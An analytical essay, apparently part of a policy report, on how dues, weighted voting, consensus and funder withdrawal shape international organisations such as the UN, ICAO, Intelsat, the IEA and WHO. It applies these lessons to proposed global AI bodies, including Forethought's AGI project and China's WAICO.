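Suppose the invented 23-member body votes on spending $3 million of core funding on independent tests of commercial AI models. States A and C, where most of the developers are based, oppose the plan, as do three small members. State B and the other 17 small members support it. As before, State A supplies 38.8 per cent of total income, State B 15 per cent, State C 10 per cent and each small member 1.81 per cent. For the double majority, the three large funders count as the contributing members.

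| Rule | For | Against | Result | Allies State A needs to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | 18 | 5 | Passes | Any 11 members |
| Votes in proportion to all contributions, simple majority | 45.8% | 54.2% | Fails | State B; or State C and one small member; or seven small members |
| Double majority | 1 contributor, 17 others | 2 contributors, 3 others | Fails | State B; or State C; or ten small members |

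The second result would change if votes followed dues alone. State A would have 22 per cent of the votes, and the supporters would win with 60 per cent. They lose only because State A's $30 million in gifts also counts. Nearly all of that money is earmarked, so it already gives State A control over its own projects, and counting it also gives State A votes on everyone else's. A charter that weights votes by payment should therefore count only dues.

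Weighted votes also let large contributors impose decisions. States A and B together provide 53.8 per cent of contributions and could adopt a budget that the other 21 members opposed. Under the double majority, they would also need the support of 11 of the 20 small members. Two of the three large funders could still refuse to pay for something, but they could not dictate the programme. The double majority makes deadlock more likely, because either the large funders or the small members can stop a decision. Higher thresholds increase that risk. Under the Global Environment Facility's rule, State A would need only one small ally to block the tests, since the two would supply 40.6 per cent of the money, leaving supporters just short of the required 60 per cent.

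State A cannot block the tests alone under any of these rules. It could do so if the body decided by consensus.

### The Kassebaum-Solomon amendment

By the early 1980s, developing countries had enough votes in the General Assembly to pass a budget without the support of the largest contributors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the states that voted against the UN General Assembly's *Financial appropriations for the year 1981*. According to the Heritage Foundation, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, complained that countries paying more than 85 per cent of the budget regularly voted against it and lost to countries paying less than 10 per cent. The contributors were less united than her complaint suggests, since Sweden and Spain voted for the 1981 appropriations.

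In 1985 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon. The Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* quotes its main provision. Starting in the 1987 financial year, the United States could not pay more than 20 per cent of the budget of the UN or any of its specialised agencies unless members received votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. The United States then owed 25 per cent of UN dues, so the amendment withheld a fifth of its share.

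The *Christian Science Monitor* argued in *Enhancing UN performance* (October 1985) that the amendment was unnecessary and would hurt allies. It pointed out that the current budget was only 1.5 per cent larger than the previous one, and that votes from developing countries had carried a recent decision to stop the growth of UN salaries. Other large contributors would probably have to cover the missing American money. Weighted voting would also have required an amendment to the UN Charter, which needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Most of the states needed to ratify the change would have been voting to reduce their own power.

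By late 1986, the United States was withholding $110 million of its $210 million assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*. The newspaper attributes most of this to the amendment, but a one-fifth cut would come to only $42 million, so other cuts must have contributed a good deal. On 19 December the Assembly adopted resolution 41/213 without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Review of the efficiency of the administrative and financial functioning*, 1986). Under the resolution, a committee of 21 states, which worked by consensus and usually included the United States, would agree on a budget ceiling in advance. The wider package called for cutting the UN's staff of 14,000 by 15 per cent.

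The resolution left the Charter's voting rule unchanged, but Kassebaum had already indicated that a committee that gave the big donors strong influence would satisfy her. In the spring of 1987 she agreed to modify her amendment. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Meeting Our U.N. Obligations* welcomed her decision but noted that the amendment had forced the United States to violate its treaty obligations.

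The United States arguably got more than it had asked for, because under consensus it could block a budget without allies. With votes in proportion to dues, it would have had 25 per cent of them. Blocking a budget that needed a two-thirds majority would have taken just over a third of the votes, so it would have needed allies with at least another 8.4 per cent.

### How consensus gives a large payer a veto

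A body decides by consensus when it adopts a proposal to which no member formally objects. In principle, this gives every member the same veto. But UN members can still end a deadlock by voting under the Charter, and whether they are willing to do so depends on who is objecting.

Suppose the invented body's members want to raise dues from $40 million to $44 million. If a small state objects, the others can call a vote and risk losing about $1.2 million if it refuses to pay. If State A objects, they risk losing its 22 per cent share. Without that share, the body would collect only $34.3 million of the approved $44 million, less than before the increase, and State A might also withdraw its gifts. Most members would rather accept a smaller budget, and the record would show that everyone agreed, with no veto or threat.

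The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, called the 1986 arrangement a "two-way veto", because both sides had to negotiate and a failure to agree would put them "back where we were". Developing countries can refuse cuts, just as the United States can refuse increases. But the two vetoes are equal only if both sides can withstand a failure to agree, and in 1986 the UN was already short of cash. Walters said the Soviet Union also cooperated with the reform, so the reform served large payers in general as well as the United States.

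The Assembly can override the veto by putting the budget to a vote, as it did in December 2007, when it adopted a budget that only the United States opposed. Even if members rarely use this option, it matters because a payer that asks for too much may be outvoted and then have to decide whether to break its obligation to pay. However, a large payer that has withheld dues before may get its way without making a threat.

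A charter could keep the benefits of consensus and limit the veto by borrowing Intelsat's 60-day rule. Members would first try to agree, and if they had not done so after 60 days, they would vote by double majority. If the vote failed, the previous year's budget would continue, so a member could delay an increase but not shut the body down.

### What the proposals for an AI body leave open

Most proposals for a global AI body describe its tasks in more detail than its finances or voting rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together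 to reduce risks.

Ho and colleagues would like broad geographic representation in the Commission's main decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. They suggest that the Collaborative could pool resources from member states and development programmes, perhaps as a partnership with companies. They set no scale of dues and no voting rule for the Commission or the Governance Organization. They acknowledge that it is unclear which procedures for the Governance Organization would be legitimate and effective while also attracting the necessary participants. Urgent risks might call for starting with a small group of leading AI states, but that group could find it harder to recruit others later.

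The four institutions would probably need different rules. Giving large funders extra votes would do the most harm in the Commission, whose value depends on its impartiality, and might be easier to accept in a research project that builds shared facilities. A single charter covering several of these functions could therefore use one voting rule for the budget and another for scientific or safety decisions.

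The jurisdictional certification plan, which Robert Trager and other researchers published in 2023, follows the aviation model. An international body would certify each country's regulation of AI instead of licensing companies itself, and member states would restrict trade with countries that failed certification. The most sensitive vote would be on whether to certify a country with large AI companies. ICAO's rule of one vote per Council member would prevent such a country from using its dues to win that vote, but the country might still try to cut the inspectors' budget. No country should vote on its own certification, and the charter should guarantee inspection funding for several years at a time.

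Votes would matter much more in the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which another group of researchers proposed the same year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, ban such work elsewhere and share the benefits. A state that controlled MAGIC's budget would control the only lawful programme of its kind. Collective funding would not prevent this unless the members also shared the votes.

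Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and notes two popular models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the European particle physics laboratory CERN. Naming either as a model gives a drafter little guidance unless the proposal also adopts its voting rule. CERN's members pay according to national income but have one vote each, so a faithful "CERN for AI" would separate votes from payment. CERN is a poor test of how that works with a dominant funder, because its largest payer supplies only about a fifth of members' contributions and the United States is not a member.

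An AI institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would give some board seats to countries because of their advanced AI. Of the 35 members of the IAEA's board, 13 have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The agency's general conference elects the other 22 for two years, with attention to regional balance. The 13 cannot win a vote by themselves, but together they can block the choice of a director general, which needs two-thirds of the board. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI body will need to represent global interests while recognising the role of leading AI powers. They leave to future work what key decisions the body would make and how its members would make them.

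Reserving board seats for states with AI capability, rather than selling them, would stop a rich state with no AI industry from buying one. But drafters would have to define capability, and measuring it by chips, data centres or leading developers would favour different countries. An outdated list of capable states could also keep a country on the board after its capability had declined. A review every three years would help, as long as the states with reserved seats could not block it.

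### The plan to copy Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan for votes and money. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would ban the training of frontier AI models outside the project. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

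Votes would be allocated by equity, and founders would invest in proportion to their shares. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would together have 15 per cent. Countries that obeyed the project's rules would share 10 per cent, and other members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy equity but not vote. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board.

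The main text and the draft treaty in the appendix differ on how members would make major decisions, such as when to deploy a model.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | AGI project, main text | AGI project, draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Needed for a major decision | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Two-thirds of votes |
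| Can the other founders block it? | Yes, if the Europeans vote together | Yes, any four of them | No, not even all eight |
| Is the budget listed as a major decision? | Yes | No | No |

The requirement that the draft treaty leaves out is the allies' main protection. Without it, the eight other founders' 15 per cent is less than half of what they need to block a decision. Their position could be even worse, because the plan does not specify whether equity without votes counts in the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the body excluded those shares from the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to take every major decision alone.

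Intelsat's treaty required allied support for budgets. The AGI plan does not list budgets among the major decisions that need such support, so the United States could presumably set them with its simple majority. It could then decide alone which safety tests to fund, even though it would need its allies' support to release a model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work.

The plan partly compensates with physical controls. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leadership could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them. These measures would be valuable because losing a vote would not stop a state that had decided to seize the project. They would be less useful against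 ordinary pressure over budgets and appointments, since few governments would shut down a data centre over a dispute about staffing.

### Whether leading AI states should have more votes

The best argument for extra votes is that the leading states will not join without them. A body that cannot inspect or influence the most advanced developers can govern little, however fair its voting rule. Forethought argues that American control is the likely alternative to an international project, so a project with an American majority and some checks by allies would still be an improvement. It concedes that this arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

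Intelsat's history partly supports this. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States kept the first negotiations away from the UN partly because it wanted weighted votes and expected developing countries to demand equal ones. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated the best terms they could. The members signed the treaty within two years of the American law that began the process, and the system covered the world by 1969. Slower talks on more equal terms might not have produced an agreement at all.

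But the United States wanted a joint system for reasons other than votes. It sought a success in the space race, influence in developing countries and an alternative to a monopoly by the American telephone company AT&T. It also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. The 1964 treaty was temporary and promised all parties a say in policy under its replacement. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, ended the American majority by capping the country's vote at 40 per cent, and added an assembly with one vote per country. The United States stayed, but it had already used its majority to shape the system's early design.

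It has also stayed in ICAO since 1944 with one vote on the Council, because its airlines need common standards and access to other countries' airspace. An AI body could offer a similar reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, much as they exclude aircraft from countries that do not meet ICAO's standards. This would work only if enough large markets took part, and a leading state might retaliate. Still, the restrictions would give that state a reason to join even without control of the votes.

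Giving one leading state extra votes may also deter another from joining. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One study that Hatz reviews attributes this to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and warns that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Forethought would encourage China to join its project, but even if China bought all 23 per cent of the equity on offer, it could not block a major decision. It would agree to stop its own frontier training in return for a minority share in a project that its main rival controlled.

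The case for extra votes is therefore stronger for a project that builds AI than for a body that sets standards or inspects developers. A leading state that joins a building project gives up exclusive control of something valuable and can reasonably ask for protection, whereas a state that joins a standards body keeps its industry and gains a say in the rules its companies will face abroad. For a standards or inspection body, a double majority on the budget should be enough. Leading states as a group could then refuse to fund work they strongly opposed, but could not use their funding to determine the result of an inspection.

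If the drafters of a building project's charter have to give one state a majority of the votes, they could at least make it temporary. Intelsat's members replaced their first treaty after nine years. Forethought's draft would allow permanent arrangements to wait until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever came first. By then the project might already have made its most important decisions under the American majority, and the United States would need the other members less. A safer charter would end the extra votes on a fixed date, before the project trained its most powerful systems, and require both groups of members to agree to any renewal.

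## Preparing for a funder that withholds money or leaves

A large funder that loses a vote can still stop paying. Dues are a legal obligation, but no court can make a government pay them, and the body must pay salaries and rent every month. The other members would have to both punish the debtor and cover the shortfall, so they often prefer to negotiate.

A threat to withdraw funding can work even if the other members doubt it. Suppose State A says it will withdraw its $38.8 million from the invented $100 million body unless the other members drop the $3 million programme of tests on commercial AI models. If they value the tests at what they cost and see a one-in-ten chance that State A means it, keeping the programme carries an expected loss of $3.9 million, so dropping it looks cheaper. However, this calculation leaves out the risk of later threats, which a state has good reason to make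 once it has got its way.

### Ways of not paying compulsory dues

The mildest way for a funder to withhold money is to pay late. The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reported in July that only 119 of the UN's 193 members had paid for the year, and that China still owed about $430 million. Late payment drains an institution's cash whatever the reason, and the other members cannot easily tell whether it is a warning or only the result of a government's budget year starting after the bill arrives.

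A state can also pay for only the parts it likes. In August 2026 the United States owed about $3 billion for UN peacekeeping and planned to pay $125 million, for operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to the Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). When a state chooses which missions to fund, its compulsory dues become much like an earmarked gift.

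National parliaments can set their own conditions on funding, as the US Congress did with the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment. In 1994 Congress capped American payments at 25 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, but the UN currently assesses the country at 26.15 per cent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a report by Congress's research service. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, the gap adds about $59 million to the American debt each year, even if the US pays everything else on time. Such a condition is hard to bargain over because the country's diplomats have no power to lift it.

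Leaving is a funder's last resort. A state that leaves gives up its vote, so threatening to leave is usually more useful to it than leaving.

### The rule that removes a debtor's vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed the dues it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the member failed to pay for reasons beyond its control, which mostly helps poor countries and those at war.

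The rule puts some pressure even on the largest payer. At 2026 rates, the United States is charged roughly $760 million a year for the regular budget and $1.3 billion for peacekeeping, so it would reach the limit with a little over $4 billion unpaid. It owed $4.26 billion on 30 September. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report from August, cites experts who warned that the country would need to pay more to keep its vote in January.

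But a state can owe almost two years' dues without any penalty, and then pay just enough to stay below the limit. The rule also does not apply to the Security Council, where the United States would keep its veto. If the invented body copied Article 19, State A could owe nearly $17.6 million in dues and still vote, and it could stop its $30 million of gifts at any time. A stricter charter might suspend the vote after one year and extend the penalty to seats on the board and expert committees. This would hurt poor members more often than rich ones, so it would need the same exception for hardship.

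### The removal of José Bustani

In May 2000 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states have destroyed such weapons, reappointed the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani as director-general by acclamation. His second four-year term was to run until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there a year before the American invasion.

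The United States first put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's executive council. The motion failed, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the members voted to remove him.

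Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. He argued that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW adapts the UN scale for its dues, so the American share was about 22 per cent. In *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003, the tribunal found that the members "felt bound" to dismiss him at the insistent request of the United States, for extremely vague reasons. It annulled the decision and awarded him his remaining salary, €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs.

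The ruling is strong evidence that American pressure caused the dismissal. It is weaker evidence that money played a part, because the judges did not need to decide whether the United States had made the threat that Bustani described. Some members may have agreed with the criticisms, and others may have wanted to end a dispute that was paralysing the organisation.

The judgment also came too late to change the result. Bustani did not ask for his job back, and the OPCW had found a successor within about two months. All members had to share the damages, so the state that had demanded the dismissal paid only part of them.

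The tribunal's reasoning is more useful to someone drafting a charter than its remedy. It held that a limited term of office protects the independence of an organisation's head, but not if members can end the term at will. Members may dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body has heard the defence. The OPCW had argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's power. *Casenote: The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* notes that the head of such a body is more than an employee, which is why the case drew attention as a possible new step in judicial control over political organs. A charter can avoid this dispute by naming the court and the grounds for dismissal in advance.

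### The threat to leave the postal union

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) sets the rates that postal services charge one another for delivering international mail. When a seller in China posts a small parcel to Chicago, the Chinese post pays the American post for the last part of the journey. Under the older rules, developing countries paid less, and China still benefited after it became a huge exporter. Sending a light parcel to an American address could cost less from China than from within the United States.

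In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union unless it could set its own rates. The union called an extraordinary congress in Geneva for September 2019, only the third in its history. Members rejected a proposal to let every country set its own rates immediately, then adopted a compromise by acclamation. It let the countries that received the most mail set their own rates from July 2020 and others follow in stages from 2021, and the United States stayed in the union.

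The threat clearly changed policy in this case. The members would hardly have called an emergency congress without it, and the United States got most of what it wanted, sooner than most other countries did. The union had already begun raising the rates for small parcels, and other importing countries had similar complaints, so the threat was not the only cause.

The pressure came mainly from the American mail market, which the other members could not have replaced. A departure would have forced postal services and online sellers to negotiate new terms with the United States. American dues mattered less, because the class system keeps the largest member's share of the budget small and the other members could easily have covered it. A ceiling on dues gives no protection against this kind of exit. Nor would it protect an AI body if the departing state was home to the developers the body inspected.

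### Pressure on the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries, publishes scenarios of future energy use that governments and companies rely on for planning. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called its projections of a peak in fossil fuel demand "total nonsense" and said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw. *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (Irish Times, 2025) and *U.S. Tells International Energy Agency to Drop Its Focus on Climate Change* (Plumer, 2026) put the American share of the IEA's budget at 14 per cent. *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (Reuters, in Offshore Engineer, 2026) puts it at about a quarter. Both figures could be right if the higher one covers only dues, since the agency also depends on voluntary contributions.

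In November 2025 the agency brought back its Current Policies scenario, which assumes that governments adopt no new energy or climate policies. In this scenario, oil demand grows from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050. In the Stated Policies scenario, which also counts proposed policies, demand peaks at 102 million by 2030.

The agency denied responding to American pressure and said it had consulted all its members, who wanted several scenarios because the outlook was more uncertain. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* describes the change as following pressure from the Trump administration. Energi Media's *IEA to project continuing oil and gas growth as U.S. arm-twisting intensifies* reports columnist Javier Blas's more cautious view that the pressure was one of several factors.

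The history supports Blas. The agency had dropped the same scenario in 2020 after campaigners complained that it understated the growth of renewable energy, and a US House committee was already asking for its return in 2024. The threat probably helped bring it back, but a scenario without new policies is legitimate analysis, especially when some governments are abandoning their climate plans.

The larger demand was that the agency drop its scenario for reaching net zero emissions by 2050. Wright gave it one year to do so at a meeting of ministers in Paris in February 2026, according to Reuters' *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (2026). Climate change had been the top priority at the previous ministerial meeting two years earlier, but this time it was missing from the list, according to Giordano's *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* (2026).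 The ministers also issued no joint statement, for the first time since 2017 according to Dawn (2026).

The Dutch chair published her own summary instead. According to the summary, released by the IEA (2026), a "large majority" of ministers stressed the need for an energy transition to combat climate change, and a wide range of them asked the secretariat to keep tracking its progress. A joint statement would have needed American consent and might have left this out, so giving up consensus allowed the other members to keep their position on record, though without a common text.

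Wright repeated the threat in September 2026. The agency's next annual outlook, published in November, nevertheless kept the net-zero scenario alongside Current Policies (Evans, 2026, *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*). The main scenarios had changed little from the year before, and the outlook suggested that global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. The United States has therefore affected the ministers' wording and probably the choice of one scenario, but has not obtained its main demand. Its deadline is February 2027, so the members do not yet know what they will lose by refusing.

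### The departure from WHO and the order of January 2026

In 2020, President Trump demanded that the World Health Organization (WHO) show independence from China, then gave notice that the United States would leave. President Biden cancelled the notice. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the influence of other states and the size of American payments compared with China's. The United States had given WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, more than any other donor.

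WHO's constitution has no exit clause. The one-year notice period for US withdrawal comes from a resolution that Congress passed in 1948, which also requires the United States to pay its dues for the current year before leaving. The United States left in January 2026 owing about $260 million for 2024 and 2025. An exit rule that exists only in the departing state's own law therefore gives other members little protection.

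The United States' departure changed WHO's size much more than its policies. WHO cut its planned budget and its workforce, but in May 2025 the members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics that the United States had refused to negotiate. They also approved the second increase in dues, which they had planned before Trump returned to office. Once the United States announced a firm decision to leave, the members had little reason to make concessions to keep it.

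On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 organisations, 31 of them UN entities. The list includes UN Women, the UN's climate treaty and its trade and development body. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says that the 66 organisations no longer serve American interests. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that for UN entities, "withdrawal" means ending participation or funding, because a state cannot formally resign from an office of an organisation to which it still belongs.

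The order followed a review of all American memberships and did not offer to reverse the decisions in return for specific reforms, so it was not a bargaining threat to the bodies on the list. But it may have made threats against other bodies more believable. When Wright told the IEA six weeks later that the United States would leave unless the agency changed, nobody could assume that the country was unwilling to leave.

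### The UN's shortage of cash

The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid dues to its regular budget, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The United States had paid nothing that year and was demanding large reforms. It paid $160 million in February 2026, but in July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the UN would have no cash after August. The US government then told Congress it planned to pay $850 million, including $725 million for the regular budget.

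That money seems to have arrived, because the American debt to the regular budget fell from more than $2 billion in August to $1.31 billion at the end of September. The payment gave the UN more time but did not end the shortage. With peacekeeping included, the United States still owed more than four times what it had just paid. In October, António Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion and told members that efficiency could not make up for unpaid dues, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reported that India called the level of unpaid dues unacceptable and peacekeeping finances "more worrisome". The next Secretary-General takes over in January with these debts unresolved.

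Part of the damage came from the UN's own rules. For decades it had to return unspent money to members as credits against their next dues, even when the money was unspent only because it had never arrived. Suppose State A withholds its $8.8 million from the invented body, and the secretariat spends that much less. Under the old UN rule, the body would lose the same sum again by owing its members $8.8 million in credits, and State A would get $1.9 million of those credits despite not having paid.

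In June 2026 the General Assembly suspended this rule for a four-year trial, during which the UN returns only money it has. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports Ramanathan's estimate that the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027. He compared the change to making a boat fit to reach the coast for repairs. A new charter should include the cash-only rule from the start, since the UN took 75 years to change the old one and did so only when it faced the prospect of collapse.

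It is hard to judge whether American pressure changed UN policy. The regular budget for 2026 is about 7 per cent smaller than the previous one, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). Washington wanted a smaller UN, but Guterres had also promoted the cuts as a way to improve efficiency, and he would have had to save money whatever the United States demanded. Withholding dues shrinks a body even if its members concede nothing, so a state that wants less spending gets part of what it wants by not paying. Concessions may not end the pressure. Some Republicans in Congress objected to the August payment because they thought the UN had not changed enough.

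### Reserves and notice periods

A body cannot force a funder to stay, but it can make the loss less sudden. If State A leaves the invented body and spending continues at $100 million, the remaining members supply $61.2 million and the body runs a deficit of $38.8 million a year. A reserve of half a year's spending, or $50 million, lasts about 15 months:

50 ÷ 38.8 × 12 ≈ 15.5

It lasts much longer if the body begins to cut early.

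| Yearly spending after State A leaves, $ million | Yearly deficit, $ million | How long a $50 million reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 38.8 | 15 months |
| 90.0 | 28.8 | 21 months |
| 80.0 | 18.8 | 32 months |
| 73.0 | 11.8 | 51 months |

The last row assumes that the body ends the $27 million of work funded by State A's earmarked money. The remaining deficit is State A's share of core funding, so members could set aside much less if they used the reserve only for core work. A reserve of $25 million, or half a year of core spending, would cover that deficit for about two years. The body would still need some money to close projects and pay severance to staff.

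Money held in reserve sits idle. If members built the $50 million reserve by adding $5 million a year to their dues, they would pay an eighth more for ten years and get no extra work in return. A large reserve also gives governments an excuse to pay late. State A would contribute 22 per cent of the reserve through its dues, so the charter should deny departing members any refund. Even so, ICAO was able to absorb the unpaid American dues of 2025 because it had spare cash.

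A notice period helps little if it covers only dues. If State A had to give a year's notice and kept paying its dues, it could still stop its gifts on the first day. The first-year deficit would be $30 million, and the reserve would last about 18 months instead of 15. If the agreements for its gifts required the same notice, the reserve would last 27 months. A charter should therefore require notice for voluntary contributions above a certain size, though some donors will respond by promising less.

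A notice period also gives members time to negotiate, as the postal union's members did. This can help the departing state as much as the others, because members make every decision that year under the threat of its departure. The charter could reduce this advantage by barring a state that has given notice from voting on budgets that cover the years after it leaves. It should also state that a departing state still owes its old debts, although collecting them would depend on that state's cooperation.

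### Early payment, replacement pledges and planned cuts

Making dues payable before the year begins would let the secretariat know how much it has before it makes commitments. A small discount for early payment or interest on late payment might help, but neither will persuade a government that is withholding money on purpose to pay. When the change takes effect, members whose financial years begin later may have to pay two bills from one budget. Poor members could pay in instalments without much risk to the body.

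Members could promise in advance to replace a lost funder's contributions. Replacing State A's dues would raise the other members' dues by 28 per cent. Replacing everything it gives would raise their total payments by 63 per cent. Few governments would promise that much, and even fewer parliaments would honour the promise. A pledge to pay up to 10 per cent more for two years is more realistic, and would bring in about $6 million a year, half of the lost core funding. Such a promise weakens the threat to leave, but it also means that a state that expects to benefit from the body's work anyway would lose less by leaving.

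Members could agree in advance on a list of what to cut first if income falls. In the invented body, the departing funder's earmarked projects could go first, then conferences and publications, with safety tests and inspections last. The funder could then no longer expect its departure to end the programme it dislikes most. Without such a list, a worried secretariat might cut that programme, hoping to win the funder back. The list will go out of date, and managers whose work is near the top will lose good staff, so members should revise it with each budget.

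Fixed terms for the head cost no money, but they make it harder to remove a head who performs badly. At ICAO, critics accused a secretary general of shelving an investigation, and a rule that protected her from dismissal would have kept members from removing her for it. Members therefore need an investigator who does not report to the head and who can send misconduct cases to an independent panel. With such a process, the OPCW's members could have found out whether the complaints about Bustani's management were true before they voted on his removal.

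If a member that is home to the leading AI developers withdrew, no reserve or pledge could make up for the loss, because the body's inspectors would have nothing important left to inspect. The kind of market access that keeps states in ICAO would be better protection against such an exit.

### When protection becomes freedom from oversight

A body that no funder can harm by withholding money may also stop listening to its members. The UN Office for Project Services, which is funded by fees rather than yearly dues from governments, built up large surpluses in the 2010s. Its managers put about $60 million of this money into ventures tied to a single businessman, and the office had little prospect of recovering much of it. The board had asked too few questions about the money, and the head of the office resigned in 2022 after journalists exposed the deals.

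Wright would say that his threats to the IEA served accountability, because the agency had drifted from the purpose governments created it for. A state that funds a body is entitled to make this complaint, and it may leave if the other members disagree. But most of the IEA's members wanted its work on climate change to continue, so giving in to his threats would have made the agency accountable to one government rather than to all its members.

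A charter can protect the body from a single funder while keeping it dependent on the members as a group. The members should approve the budget every year and be able to cut it by an ordinary vote that includes members who pay little. The reserve needs an upper limit, perhaps half a year's spending, and any money above that should go back to members who have paid in full. The secretariat should need the board's permission to spend from the reserve and should not be able to make risky investments with it.

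An external auditor and an independent investigator should report directly to the board and publish their findings, so that members have a better way to pursue a complaint than withholding money. Members might also schedule a review of the mandate every seven or eight years, at which they can end programmes that no longer have enough support. The reserve should pay for closing those programmes in an orderly way, but not for continuing them after members have voted to end them.

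## Judging the charter of the World AI Cooperation Organization

The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) can be checked against these safeguards. It had not taken effect when China ratified it in November 2026, so WAICO has no record of decisions to examine. But the agreement's terms already show how well the other members would be protected if one state supplied most of the money.

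### From proposal to first ratification

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that China provisionally planned to put the headquarters there. So China named itself as host a year before any other government signed.

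Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General attending, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. By November, Chinese officials counted 38 founding members. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, names 37 of them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list does not include the United States, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

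Signing commits a government to little, since it normally owes no dues until it ratifies. Of the eight states that signed at the end of July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. The others used diplomats already posted to China, according to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a Chinese state television report. Ratifications will therefore be a better measure of support than the number of founders. China became the first to ratify when its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

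Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the details of the charter as "still under wraps" after the 2025 proposal. The terms on finance and voting have since become public. Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy, has a copy of the agreement, and Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has published an analysis of its main articles.

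### What WAICO would do

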